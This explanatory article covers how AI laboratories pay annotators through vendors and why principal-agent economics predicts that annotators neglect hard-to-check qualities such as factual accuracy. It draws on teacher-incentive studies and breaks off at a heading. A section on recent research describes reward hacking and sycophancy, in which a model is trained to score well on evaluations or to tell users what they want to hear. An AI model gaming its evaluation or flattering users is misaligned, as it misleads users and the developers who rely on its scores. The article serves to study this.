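# Why paid annotators drift toward easy-to-verify work, and what alignment data loses

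## How companies buy human judgments to train AI

Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, pay people called annotators to judge, rank, correct and write material for training and testing those models. Many annotators work through vendors, companies that recruit and pay them on behalf of AI laboratories. Annotators' judgments matter a great deal for alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developers and users intend, because nobody has a formula for an honest or helpful answer. Developers instead collect people's opinions of particular answers and train the model on those.

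A buyer can check some parts of this work in seconds and other parts hardly at all. Pay and continued employment tend to depend on the parts the buyer can check, so annotators have a reason to put their effort there. Drift is this shift of effort toward qualities and tasks that are easy to check. If drift goes far enough, a laboratory can end up with data that looks neat and consistent but carries little information about whether the answers were honest or helped the user.

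### From the order to the trained model

Suppose a student with a full-time job asks a chatbot for a study plan. The student has an accounting exam in sixteen weeks, can study four hours a week, and wants the plan as a table in under 300 words. The laboratory that runs the chatbot has its model produce two answers. Answer A is a tidy table of sixteen rows, followed by an assurance that the plan will get the student through. Answer B has a similar but slightly less tidy table and a warning that four hours a week will probably not cover the syllabus, so a later exam date may be wiser. The laboratory sends this pair and thousands of others to a vendor, with instructions for judging them, a price and a deadline.

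The vendor then recruits annotators. *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, draws on interviews with more than 30 workers and describes how one of them joined Mercor, a large vendor based in San Francisco. She talked on camera to an AI interviewer, signed a contract, agreed to a background check and to monitoring software on her computer, and joined a Slack channel where several hundred people were already working. Managers called the laboratory only "the client", and projects in this industry go by code names, so the annotator who judges the study plan may not know whose model wrote it or what the judgment is for.

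The annotator reads both answers and picks the better one. In many projects, the annotator also marks how much better it is and adds a sentence of explanation. A reviewer, often another contractor, may then accept the item, correct it or send it back. The vendor delivers the results as preference data, in which each record holds the request, two or more model answers and the annotator's choice of the better one.

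The laboratory uses these records to train a reward model, which is a model that predicts which answers people will prefer and then serves to train another model. The reward model gives every answer a single number, r. A standard formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns the difference between two such numbers into a probability:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

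If both answers have the same number, the probability that the annotator chooses A is one half. If A's number is higher by 1, the probability is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. A record in which the annotator chose A slightly raises A's number and lowers B's. It also tends to raise the numbers of other answers that resemble A, because the reward model generalizes from features of the text.

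In the last step, the chatbot writes answers to new requests, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because otherwise training tends to produce strange text that gets undeserved high scores. The method is economically attractive because annotators don't have to look at these new answers, so a limited number of paid judgments can steer a far larger amount of training.

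The reward model normally trains on the annotator's choice alone, without the reason for it. One annotator may pick answer A because its table is tidy. Another may pick A after studying the syllabus for an hour and concluding that B's warning was wrong. Both choices produce the same record. If most annotators judge by tidiness, the reward model will score tidiness highly, and the chatbot's answers will become tidier (and in this example more reassuring) whether or not students are better off.

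### Comparing answers, writing rubrics and red teaming

Comparison is the simplest of the three kinds of work that matter here. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* likens what AI companies look for to editorial work, such as judging whether a text is clear and accurate.

Writing a rubric is more demanding for the annotator. A rubric is a list of criteria that a person or another model uses to grade an answer. An accountant who teaches exam courses might write one for the study plan that gives 2 points if the table has sixteen rows, 4 if the topics match the current syllabus, and 4 if the answer does not promise a pass. If both tables match the syllabus, answer A gets 6 out of 10 and answer B gets 10. During training, a grading model can apply the rubric to each new answer, and the total replaces the reward model's score. The accountant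 decides the criteria once, in advance, and they apply to every later answer, so a criterion the accountant forgot is missing from every grade.

Rubric work is divided into several jobs. Among the workers Dzieza interviewed, some wrote rubrics, some graded them, and some applied them to a chatbot's answers. Others wrote the ideal answer that a rubric describes, which the industry calls a golden output. Some laboratories want rubrics only for tasks at which their model still fails, so the annotator must first invent a "stumper", a request the model can't handle. In the most elaborate projects, a team of professionals role-plays an office and produces a hundred or more documents about, say, a fictional mining company considering a move into the data center business. A second team uses the documents to devise stumpers and matching rubrics.

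Red teaming means deliberately searching for inputs or situations in which a model behaves harmfully. A red teamer might try to get a chatbot to help find a leaked exam paper, or see whether it will go along with a plan to study for four nights without sleep. Unlike a stumper, which shows that a model cannot do something, a successful red-team attempt shows that it does something it should not. Nobody knows beforehand how many harmful behaviors there are to find, so a company paying for a week of red teaming that finds nothing may not know whether the model is safe or the search was lazy.

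### How vendors pay and how they check

Most advertised jobs pay by the hour. AITraining.jobs, a site that reads vendors' public job boards every hour, listed roughly 5,000 open roles on December 4, 2026, of which 3,988 stated an hourly rate, according to its *AI Training Rate Card*. Vendors often combine the hourly rate with a time limit for each item. The main alternative is a piece rate, a fixed sum per finished item. With either method, a vendor may add a bonus, for instance for scoring above some threshold or finishing a batch before a deadline. Red teaming sometimes runs on bounties, a practice from computer security in which the searcher earns money only for a finding that meets the buyer's conditions.

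To check the work, vendors rely heavily on gold questions, which are items with known answers hidden among ordinary ones. The vendor in the study-plan example might include a pair in which one answer adds up the study hours wrongly. Software then counts how many such pairs each annotator gets right, which costs almost nothing. But someone has to settle the right answer beforehand, which is easy for a wrong sum and hard for the choice between A and B.

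The agreement rate records how often an annotator's labels match those of other annotators or an expert, and it needs no such key. If two people choose A for the pair and a third chooses B, the third person's agreement rate falls, even if only that person opened the syllabus. With two answers to choose from, people who guess at random will agree half the time, so an agreement rate of 70% is less impressive than it sounds.

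In a review, a second person reads the finished item. Reviewers with their own quotas may read fast. An audit is slower, with an expert carefully re-examining a sample of finished items.

### What it costs to find out whether an answer is good

Verification cost is the time, skill or money needed to find out whether a piece of work has a given quality. A single answer has a separate verification cost for each quality, and these costs differ widely for answer A.

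Checking the format takes seconds, since anyone can see whether there are sixteen rows and a short program can count the words. Checking the facts takes perhaps fifteen minutes, because someone has to look up the exam date and compare the topics with the official syllabus. Checking whether the plan worked for the student takes at least four months, and even a pass would not settle whether answer B would have served the student better. To find that out, somebody would have to follow many students, some with each kind of answer.

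At $50 an hour, a ten-second format check costs about 14 cents and a fifteen-minute fact check costs $12.50. For an order of 100,000 comparisons, a buyer would pay about $14,000 to check all the formatting and $1.25 million to check all the facts. Checking the effect on users has no price per item, because it takes a research project that runs for months.

Honesty falls somewhere in between. The assurance in answer A may be a fair estimate of the odds or a comforting falsehood. To tell which, an annotator needs to know how many candidates pass and how much they studied, which can be learned but takes time.

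Quick work and careful work can lead to the same answer, so the answer alone may not show how carefully an annotator worked. If an annotator reports having checked the syllabus, the surest way for the buyer to test the report is to check the syllabus again, which adds to the work the buyer already paid for.

### The market in late 2026

The main buyers are the developers of the largest models. Zhidongxi (2026), a Chinese technology outlet summarizing reporting by The Information, listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among Mercor's main clients, along with younger labs such as Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) named Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing as sellers alongside Mercor. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026)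 added Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1, and called them all labor middlemen.

More figures are public for Mercor than for most of its rivals. Its co-founder Foody (2026) announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* on November 10 that investors had put in $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double that of October 2025 (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in all of 2025, and by June annualized revenue had reached $2 billion. About 91% of the half-year's revenue came from model developers, according to the financial document that Zhidongxi summarized, and about two-thirds of revenue went to the contractors. On that split, an annotator who earns $50 an hour costs the laboratory about $75, and contractors together receive roughly $2.3 million a day. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar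 Gig Economy*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, put the daily figure at a little over $1.5 million in November 2025.

Figures for the size of the workforce need more caution. Foody counted more than five million experts in Mercor's network, but Dzieza's feature, some months earlier, gave the company's own figure of about 30,000 professionals working in a given week. Even with rapid growth since then, only a small part of the network can have paid work at any one time.

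Total spending is harder to estimate. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), a recruiting company's blog post, cites a TIME estimate that each leading laboratory spent about $1 billion a year on human-made data. That 2025 estimate is probably too low now, because a single vendor was taking in money at twice that rate by June 2026.

Pay varies widely. The median advertised rate across 49 platforms was $50 an hour on December 5, 2026, according to AITraining.jobs' front page. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) relayed rates for professionals that Bloomberg had found in recruiters' advertisements.

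| Work | Advertised hourly rate | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry-level annotation | $15 | 2025–26 | Lu |
| All kinds of work, median | $50 | December 2026 | AITraining.jobs |
| All kinds of work, typical range | $35–$150 | December 2026 | AITraining.jobs |
| Law, medicine and finance, median at the lowest-paying platform | $24 | Nov.–Dec. 2026 | AITraining.jobs |
| Law, medicine and finance, median at the highest-paying platform | $300 | Nov.–Dec. 2026 | AITraining.jobs |
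| Software engineers | up to $120 | October 2026 | PYMNTS |
| Condensed matter physicists | $170 | October 2026 | PYMNTS |
| Civil rights attorneys | up to $400 | October 2026 | PYMNTS |
| Startup chief executives and venture capital partners | up to $1,000 | November 2025 | Slashdot |

These are offered rates, and actual weekly earnings can be quite different. In the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, US data workers' complaints include waiting for work and unpaid training time. The gap between $24 and $300 for the same broad field is also a reason not to treat a high rate or a professional title as a measure of how carefully anyone did the work.

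Rubrics are a major reason professionals have spread through this market. Dzieza reported that chatbots trained on people's ratings became good at sounding intelligent but remained too unreliable for much real work. Programming was the exception, because a computer can run code and check whether it works, which lets a model improve by trial and error without human judgments. There is no such test for a financial analysis or an advertising text. To create one, the laboratories have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write rubrics, which describe in detail what good work in their field looks like. Contrary Research, which studies private companies for investors, now lists rubric development among Mercor's products, alongside the older business of collecting preferences. Companies outside AI have also begun to buy custom tests from Mercor that measure models against their own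 standards. Mercor expects model developers to supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030.

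## Predicting which parts of a job an annotator will neglect

Economists call the person who wants work done the principal and the person who does it the agent. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out what happens when the principal can measure only some parts of the agent's job. In annotation, the principal is the laboratory or its vendor, and the agent is the annotator. Checking a study plan's format and checking its facts are two parts of the annotator's job.

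The model predicts drift by assuming only that annotators have limited energy and respond to pay, not that they are lazy or dishonest.

### Effort, cost and pay

The annotator chooses how much effort, in hours a day, to put into format (t1) and facts (t2). This effort has a private cost C(t1, t2), which covers tiredness, boredom and the lost chance to do other things with the time. It also produces data worth B(t1, t2) to the buyer.

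The buyer doesn't see the efforts. It sees a format score x, which equals t1 plus random noise with variance σ², and it has no usable measure of t2. It pays a fixed wage β plus a bonus α for each unit of the score:

pay = αx + β

In practice, α is larger than the bonus in the contract if an annotator can lose future work because of a low score. An hourly wage therefore has a positive α if low scores can lead to dismissal.

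Holmström (2016), in the Nobel lecture *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, explained why it makes sense to study linear pay, which rises by the same amount with each unit of output. A salesperson who has already met a monthly target, or can see that it is out of reach, has a reason to hold the remaining sales until next month. Under linear pay, each sale earns the same whenever it happens, so the salesperson gains nothing by shifting it. The linear model describes vendors' threshold bonuses only roughly.

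The annotator weighs average pay against the private cost and against the unpleasantness of uncertain income. If r measures how much the annotator dislikes risk, the job is worth

αt1 + β − C(t1, t2) − ½rσ²α²

to the annotator. The last term is zero for someone who cares only about average pay.

Now consider one more minute on format. It earns a little more bonus and costs a little more effort, and the annotator will keep adding minutes until the two are equal. Write C1 for the marginal cost of format effort, meaning the cost of a little more of it, and C2 for the marginal cost of fact effort. The annotator's choice then satisfies two conditions:

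α = C1 and 0 = C2

Fact-checking earns no bonus, so the annotator does it only until doing more would feel like a burden.

### The best bonus when only one quality is measurable

Effort on format usually makes effort on facts harder, and vice versa. After two hours of counting rows, an annotator finds the next hour with an accounting syllabus harder to face. Economists call such tasks substitutes, and *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) gives the standard definition, under which effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other. In symbols, C12 is positive, where C12 is the rate at which format effort raises the marginal cost of checking facts. C11 and C22 are the rates at which each task's marginal cost rises with effort on that same task.

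Suppose the buyer raises the bonus slightly and the annotator responds with a small increase dt1 in format effort. The marginal cost of fact-checking must stay at zero, so fact effort has to change by

dt2 = −(C12/C22) × dt1

To get one more unit of work on format, the buyer has to raise the bonus by C11 − C12²/C22 and loses C12/C22 units of fact-checking.

The best contract maximizes the total surplus, which is the value of the data minus the annotator's effort cost and risk cost. The fixed wage β drops out because it only moves money from one party to the other. At the best bonus, a small further increase must bring gains and losses that cancel. Writing B1 and B2 for the value to the buyer of one more unit of format effort and fact effort, this means

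B1 − α − B2·C12/C22 = rσ²α(C11 − C12²/C22)

and solving for α gives Holmstrom and Milgrom's result:

α = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / [1 + rσ²(C11 − C12²/C22)]

The numerator is the value of an extra unit of format work minus the value of the fact-checking it displaces. The denominator reduces the bonus further if the format score is noisy and the annotator dislikes risk. The ease of measuring format affects the formula only through σ², and the best bonus can still be zero when the measure is perfect (σ² = 0).

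A buyer could estimate the displacement ratio by paying a format bonus on some batches and not on others, having an expert check the facts in both groups, and comparing how much format improved with how much factual accuracy declined.

### A worked example

Take the private cost

C = ½t1² + ½t2² + ½t1t2 − 3(t1 + t2)

The squared terms make each kind of work more tiring as the hours add up, and the product term makes each kind more tiring the more time the annotator spends on the other. The last term represents the satisfaction of doing the job, which outweighs the effort for the first few hours. Here C11 and C22 equal 1 and C12 equals ½, so each extra hour on format displaces half an hour on facts.

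The annotator's two conditions are t1 + ½t2 − 3 = α and t2 + ½t1 − 3 = 0. Solving them gives t1 = 2 + 4α/3 and t2 = 2 − 2α/3. With no bonus, the annotator spends two hours on each task. With a bonus of 1.5, the annotator spends four hours on format and one on facts. With a bonus of 3, the annotator spends six hours on format and stops checking facts.

Whether the shift is harmful depends on what the buyer needs. The table shows two buyers, both with a noiseless format score. An hour of fact-checking is worth twice as much as an hour on format to the first buyer (B1 = 1, B2 = 2) and half as much to the second (B1 = 2, B2 = 1).

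| Bonus on format | Hours on format, facts | Data value, facts matter more | Surplus, facts matter more | Data value, format matters more | Surplus, format matters more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 2 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 4, 1 | 6 | 10.5 | 9 | 13.5 |
| 3 | 6, 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |

Whether drift is a problem depends on the purpose of the data. The buyer who mostly needs correct facts should pay no bonus, since B1 − ½B2 is zero. A bonus makes the annotator work up to six hours instead of four, but the value of the data doesn't change. Anyone looking at hours worked and format scores would conclude that the bonus was a success. The buyer who mostly needs good formatting should pay 1.5, even though that bonus halves the fact-checking.

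Noise would lower the second buyer's bonus. If rσ² were 2, the formula would give a bonus of 1.5/2.5, or 0.6, and the annotator would spend about 2.8 hours on format and 1.6 on facts.

If facts were worth four times as much as format, the formula would give a bonus of −1, which penalizes good formatting. No sensible buyer would offer this, because an annotator could earn more by deliberately leaving the row count wrong. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that where workers can freely lower their own scores, the practical choice is a bonus of zero.

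A buyer may also have a noisy but usable measure of factual accuracy, such as an expert's check of a few items. Holmström points out that the buyer can then encourage the neglected task either by paying for the noisy measure or by cutting the bonus on the good one. In the example, paying 1.5 on both tasks leads the annotator to spend three hours on each. But a bonus on a noisy measure makes the annotator's income depend partly on luck, and the annotator will want compensation for that. If the buyer cuts the format bonus first, a smaller bonus on facts is enough.

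### When a fixed wage is best

Holmstrom and Milgrom's Proposition 1 covers a more extreme case. Their example is a homeowner who hires a contractor for a renovation. The homeowner can see whether the job finishes on time but can't measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. Three assumptions matter:

- The contractor has one pool of attention, so the private cost depends only on total time and not on how the contractor divides it.
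- The contractor is content to work up to some total, written t̄ (t-bar), without any bonus. Beyond that point, more work is unpleasant.
- A job with no attention at all to the unmeasured qualities is worthless to the homeowner, however punctual it is.

Under these assumptions the best linear contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk at all.

The proof has three cases. With a fixed wage and no bonus, the contractor works t̄ hours and doesn't care how they are divided between punctuality and detail, so he will accept the best division if the homeowner asks for it. With any positive bonus for punctuality, an hour spent on punctuality pays more than an hour spent on detail and is no more tiring, so the contractor puts every hour into punctuality and the result is worthless. With a negative bonus, the contractor ignores the deadline and works less than t̄,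 which is also worse than the fixed wage.

Suppose an annotator is willing to spend twenty minutes on a study plan. Under a fixed wage, the guidelines can allot five minutes to the table and fifteen to the syllabus, and the annotator has no reason to do otherwise. A one-cent bonus for the table is enough to shift all twenty minutes to it. The annotator follows the written instructions on how to divide the time only when pay doesn't favor one task.

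Real annotators won't respond so sharply to one cent. They get bored counting rows, and many would feel bad about skipping the syllabus altogether. The earlier example, in which a bonus of 1.5 halves the fact-checking and only a bonus of 3 eliminates it, is probably closer to how most people behave. Proposition 1 is useful as the limiting case because it shows the trouble doesn't come from risk or from a noisy measure.

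Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that penalties for late completion are common in commercial construction but surprisingly rare in home remodeling, even though delays upset homeowners a great deal. They argue that commercial projects are more standardized, which lets the buyer specify and monitor quality. The buyer can then reward speed with less risk that quality will suffer. By the same reasoning, a piece rate is less dangerous for labeling whether code runs than for judging whether advice is honest.

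### Why the theory needs people who do some good work unpaid

Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed that a worker "may take pleasure in working up to some limit", whereas in most earlier models workers did nothing without a bonus. Economists call this willingness to work without a bonus intrinsic motivation. In the model, the marginal cost of effort is negative for the first hours of work, and the case for a fixed wage depends on this.

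The numerical example shows how if we remove the satisfaction term −3(t1 + t2). Without a bonus, the annotator now does nothing. With a bonus on format, the annotator works on format for α hours but still doesn't check facts, because even the first minute of fact-checking takes effort and earns nothing. The formula for the best bonus no longer applies, since it holds only if the annotator puts some effort into both tasks. For the buyer with B1 = 1, the best bonus rises from zero to 1, the full value of the format work, because there is no fact-checking left to lose. If data without any fact-checking are worthless, as in Proposition 1, neither a fixed wage nor a format bonus will produce anything of value, so the buyer needs either a measure of factual accuracy, even a rough one, or different annotators.

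A buyer does worse when it can't tell which annotators have the satisfaction term and must offer everyone the same contract. If half of them have it, the best bonus is about 0.43, which reduces fact-checking by a seventh among that half and gets less than half an hour of format work a day from each of the others.

In *Misaligned Agents*, Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) model managers who divide a company's resources between a well-measured goal and a poorly measured one. They show that the company should hire a manager who cares more about the poorly measured goal than the company itself does. This preference counteracts the bonus's pull toward the well-measured goal, so the company can keep strong incentives for the goal it measures well. Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is instead to weaken incentives, unless the buyer can divide the tasks between different workers.

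If the satisfaction from fact-checking in the annotation example rises from 3 to 4.5 and nothing else changes, the annotator spends one hour on format and four on facts without a bonus. With a format bonus of 1.5, the annotator spends three hours on each, exactly as if the buyer were also paying 1.5 for facts. An accountant who can't stand a wrong syllabus would therefore check facts without a bonus for it, which the buyer has no way to calculate anyway.

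This result describes ideal hiring and assumes that the company can tell what applicants care about. A vendor that recruits thousands of people through short interviews may not be able to tell, and applicants have good reason to say they love checking facts. Chaigneau and Sahuguet also predict that companies will compete for people with the right bias and so have to pay them more.

Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak found that an organization with a mission can rely less on bonuses if it hires people who share the mission. That is hard to do when annotators don't know who the buyer is. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole showed that competition for talented workers can push employers toward more performance pay, which attracts the most able workers but shifts effort toward whatever is easiest to measure. Vendors competing for the same lawyers and physicists could therefore make drift worse, even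 if each of them would prefer not to.

### When checking one thing makes another easier

Effort on one task can make another task easier. An annotator has to open the official syllabus to confirm that the sixteen rows of a study plan cover the right topics, and checking the exam date there takes little extra work. Economists call such tasks complements. C12 is then negative, and a bonus on one task raises effort on both.

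Changing the cost function to

C = ½t1² + ½t2² − ½t1t2 − (t1 + t2)

gives an annotator who again spends two hours on each task without a bonus. A bonus of 1.5 on the measured task now leads to four hours on it and three on the unmeasured one, where the earlier annotator cut the unmeasured task to one hour. For the buyer who values facts twice as much, the best bonus rises from zero to 2. That is more than the measured work is worth by itself, because the bonus also brings in fact-checking that the buyer couldn't pay for directly.

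Predicting neglect requires knowing both how hard a quality is to measure and whether the work that earns the bonus takes time and attention away from that quality or helps the annotator attend to it. Looking up the pass rate might help an annotator judge whether an assurance is honest, but counting words won't. A tight time limit per item makes the tasks compete more, since every minute spent on one then comes out of the others.

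### Measures that reward the wrong thing

In the model so far, the format score does measure format effort, but facts have no score. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) studies a different problem, in which the measure itself differs from what the principal wants. It shows that pay based on such a measure generally fails to produce the best effort, even if the agent doesn't mind risk.

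An annotator can raise their agreement rate by working out which answer is better (effort e1) or by guessing which answer other annotators will pick (effort e2). Suppose the agreement rate x rises equally with both, so x = e1 + e2, but the buyer gets value only from e1. Holmström uses this simple case in the lecture, calling e2 "manipulation". If the cost of effort is ½e1² + ½e2², an annotator offered a bonus α puts α units of effort into each activity, and the surplus is α − α². A bonus equal to the full value of honest work, α = 1, yields no surplus, because the cost of guessing cancels the net gain from honest work. The best bonus is ½, which gives a surplus of ¼. If guessing were impossible, the surplus could reach ½.

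More generally, if the value of the work is p1e1 + p2e2 and the measure is g1e1 + g2e2, the best bonus with this cost function is

α = (p1g1 + p2g2) / (g1² + g2²)

The numerator is large when the measure responds to the same efforts that create value. In *Contracting with Moral Hazard*, Georgiadis (2022) gives the general rule that incentives should be stronger the better the measure matches the principal's preferences.

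Collecting more labels per item wouldn't help in this example, because there is no random noise for averaging to remove. An annotator who guesses well will still agree with the others, however many there are. The buyer would need a different measure, such as an expert's judgment.

In Baker's own version, the agent privately knows when effort will change the measure. An annotator who has learned to recognize gold questions has this knowledge. Careful work is worth about the same to the buyer on every item, but it raises the annotator's score only on the gold questions.

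Tying strong bonuses to a distorted measure can be expensive. Holmström recounts how branch managers at Wells Fargo, under tightening sales targets, opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The accounts brought in about $2.6 million, but they led to $185 million in penalties and damaged the bank's reputation.

### What recent work on AI training adds

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 apply this theory to the AI model, with the developer as principal and the model in training as agent. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, have the most direct translation. Reward hacking means scoring well on the evaluation without doing what the developer wanted. In their setup an AI system divides a fixed budget of effort among many qualities of its output, and the evaluation covers only some of them. Let w be the true value of a quality to the developer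 and r the weight that the reward model places on it. A number λ between 0 and 1 stands for how far the evaluation drives the system's behavior, as opposed to aims it has absorbed from the developer. The system then behaves as if a quality had the weight

λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ)w if it does not.

Dividing this weight by w gives Wang and Huang's distortion index. The index is lowest for qualities that the evaluation leaves out, and Wang and Huang prove that these qualities never get more effort than they should and usually get less. Only absorbed aims produce effort on these qualities, so they play the role that intrinsic motivation plays for a human worker.

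Suppose a developer values user satisfaction, factual accuracy and long-term benefit equally, each with w = 1. The reward model gives satisfaction a weight of 1.5 and accuracy 0.5, and doesn't cover long-term benefit. With λ = 0.8, the indices are 1.4, 0.6 and 0.2. If returns to effort are logarithmic, the system will put about 64% of its effort into satisfaction, 27% into accuracy and 9% into long-term benefit, instead of a third into each. This is how Wang and Huang explain sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If annotators can't distinguish a correct but uncomfortable answer from a wrong but pleasing one, the reward model will overvalue pleasing answers.

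Neglect can therefore happen twice, first among annotators who skip the facts and then in the chatbot trained on their choices.

The index is easier to use with a reward model than with a human contract, because a developer can compute r by testing how the model's score responds to changes in an answer. Wang and Huang treat an index above 1 as a sign of too much effort, but with a fixed budget, a quality's index matters relative to the others. A quality at 1.1 will get too little effort if the rest are at 2. They also show that some distortion is inevitable, but not how large it is. It will be small if λ is small or if unevaluated qualities improve along with evaluated ones. They leave experiments to future work.

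A further prediction is that evaluation will cover less of what tool-using AI agents can do as they gain tools, unless spending on it grows as fast as the number of tool pairs. Each pair can interact in ways that need checking, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of tools, from 10 pairs with 5 tools to 190 with 20. People who judge the work of such agents would also have that many more interactions to check.

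Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found experimental evidence of a related effect in *Misaligned by Design*. They trained image classifiers, including one that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, where missing a case is far worse than a false alarm. The standard approach is to account for this during training by giving pneumonia cases more weight, here 99 to 1. This did worse than training without weights and adjusting the predictions afterward, even when the results were scored with those same weights. For pneumonia, this held in every run and at every stage of training. They attribute this to a classifier having two tasks, learning to tell images apart and choosing what to report. The weights give the right incentive for choosing but weaken the incentive for learning. Similarly, an annotator who faces a huge penalty for missing a harmful answer and almost none for a false alarm might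 flag nearly everything and have little reason to study the borderline cases.

Most research on annotators' contracts addresses a narrower question. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models annotation quality as a single number between 0 and 1, with higher quality requiring more effort. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) likewise looks for contracts that make good annotation the annotator's best choice. Models with one overall quality can help a company decide how much effort to pay for, but they can't represent an annotator who gets better at formatting and worse at facts. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) lets tasks differ in difficulty. Harder tasks may then need larger bonuses or more frequent checks, and the checks may cost more, but the best policy for a mix of easy and hard tasks is left for later research.

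Li and Yang (2018), in *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology*, added the cost of monitoring to Holmstrom and Milgrom's setting. They found that an employer should spend more on assessing a task the more the worker is inclined to neglect it under the contract as a whole. This suggests that the first buyer in the worked example should spend a limited checking budget on the syllabus, even though a format check costs only a few cents.

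## What happened when schools and factories paid for one part of a job

Testing the multitask model requires measuring both the work that earns a bonus and the work that doesn't. Employers usually have no good measure of the latter, which is often why it earns no bonus. Economists have got around this in schools by looking at exams and subjects that didn't affect teachers' rewards, and in Chinese factories by secretly hiring inspectors.

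### Prizes for teachers in Kenya

Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) analyzed a randomized trial in western Kenya in which a Dutch charity, International Child Support, offered prizes to teachers in 50 of 100 schools, chosen at random. The other 50 schools were the comparison group. In 1998 and 1999, teachers of grades 4 to 8 in the highest-scoring and most improved schools won suits, tea sets, bed linens and similar goods worth 21 to 43% of a typical monthly salary. The charity had enough prizes for 24 of the 50 schools, so most teachers could hope to win.

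The prize formula averaged scores on the government's district exams over every student enrolled at the start. To discourage teachers from pushing weak students out, it counted a missed multiple-choice exam as 15 out of 100, probably less than a student would score by guessing, and a missed English essay as zero.

By the second year, the formula score was 0.22 standard deviations higher in the program schools than in the comparison schools. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations moves a student from the 50th percentile to the 54th. But most of this gain came from getting more students to sit the exams. An average test-taker scored 38 points and an absent student counted as about 13, so each additional test-taker raised the total by about 25 points. Seven more students in every hundred sat the exams, which added about 1.8 points to the average. Higher scores among test-takers added only about 1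 point. The dropout rate, which the rule was meant to reduce, didn't change.

The charity also gave students its own exams, which did not affect the prizes. In the second year, the program raised scores on the government exams by about 0.14 standard deviations and had almost no effect on scores on the charity's exams. Teachers were absent from school about 20% of the time both before and during the program, and observers saw no change in how they taught. But headmasters in program schools were 7 percentage points more likely to report extra test-preparation sessions, in which teachers told students, among other things, never to leave a multiple-choice question blank.

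Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said the program had led them to assign more homework, but students' reports showed no difference in homework between the two groups of schools. A vendor that asks annotators whether they checked the facts should likewise expect them to overstate how much they checked.

The trial is stronger evidence about what teachers did than about what students failed to learn. The difference between the gains on the two sets of exams was not statistically significant. In the second year, the charity also switched most of its exam questions from multiple choice to fill-in-the-blank. In the first year, when both sets were multiple choice, the program's estimated effect was about 0.05 standard deviations on each.

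None of the unpaid measures got clearly worse, either. The multitask model predicts a decline only if the paid and unpaid tasks compete, and here they may not have competed. Teachers held the extra sessions in the evenings, on weekends and during vacations, so they didn't have to give up ordinary lessons.

### Chicago's two exams

Chicago ran a larger program with higher stakes, but without random assignment. From the 1996–97 school year, students in grades 3, 6 and 8 had to reach minimum scores in math and reading on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. Those who fell short went to summer school, and those who failed again repeated the grade. The city put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its students met the national norm in reading, and its staff could lose their jobs if it didn't improve.

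*Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) uses the records of several hundred thousand students to compare scores under the policy with what earlier trends predicted. By 2000, math scores were about 0.3 standard deviations higher than predicted and reading scores about 0.2 higher. Other large Midwestern cities, such as Milwaukee and St. Louis, had no comparable rise.

The same students also took a state exam that had no consequences under the city's policy. Their scores on it had been rising for years, and in most grades they didn't rise any faster once the policy began. After accounting for the earlier trend, Jacob found a slightly negative effect.

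This is less conclusive evidence of teaching to the test than it seems, as Jacob explained in Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*. Over the whole decade, Chicago's students improved about as much on the state exam as on the city's, and the city's exam stands out only in comparison with the earlier trends. The state exam also put more weight on solving problems and less on computation, and students may have tried harder on the city's exam because a low score could hold them back a year.

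Results on individual questions are more informative, because Jacob could compare how different groups of students did on the same questions. After adjusting for difficulty, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic math, such as computation, and by 1.7 points on more complex skills, such as estimation and word problems. Basic math made up a large part of the exam and is probably easier to drill.

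In reading, students improved about equally on every type of question, but more toward the end of the exam. Correct answers rose by 3.6 points in the first fifth of the questions and by 6.7 points in the last fifth. This suggests students concentrated for longer, which helps on an exam but isn't the same as reading better.

Jacob also compared subjects. In the grades with suitable data, scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations in math and 0.17 in reading, which counted, and by 0.08 in science and 0.05 in social studies, which didn't. A before-and-after comparison can't show whether science and social studies would have improved faster if teachers had spent less time on math and reading.

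Schools also changed which students counted. The city's reports excluded the scores of many special education students. In the lowest-performing schools, the proportion of weak sixth graders in special education rose by half. The share of second graders repeating the year doubled, which gave those students another year before the grade 3 exam. Some teachers cheated, but Jacob cites an estimate that cheating explains only a very small part of the citywide gains.

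### Questions that teachers can predict

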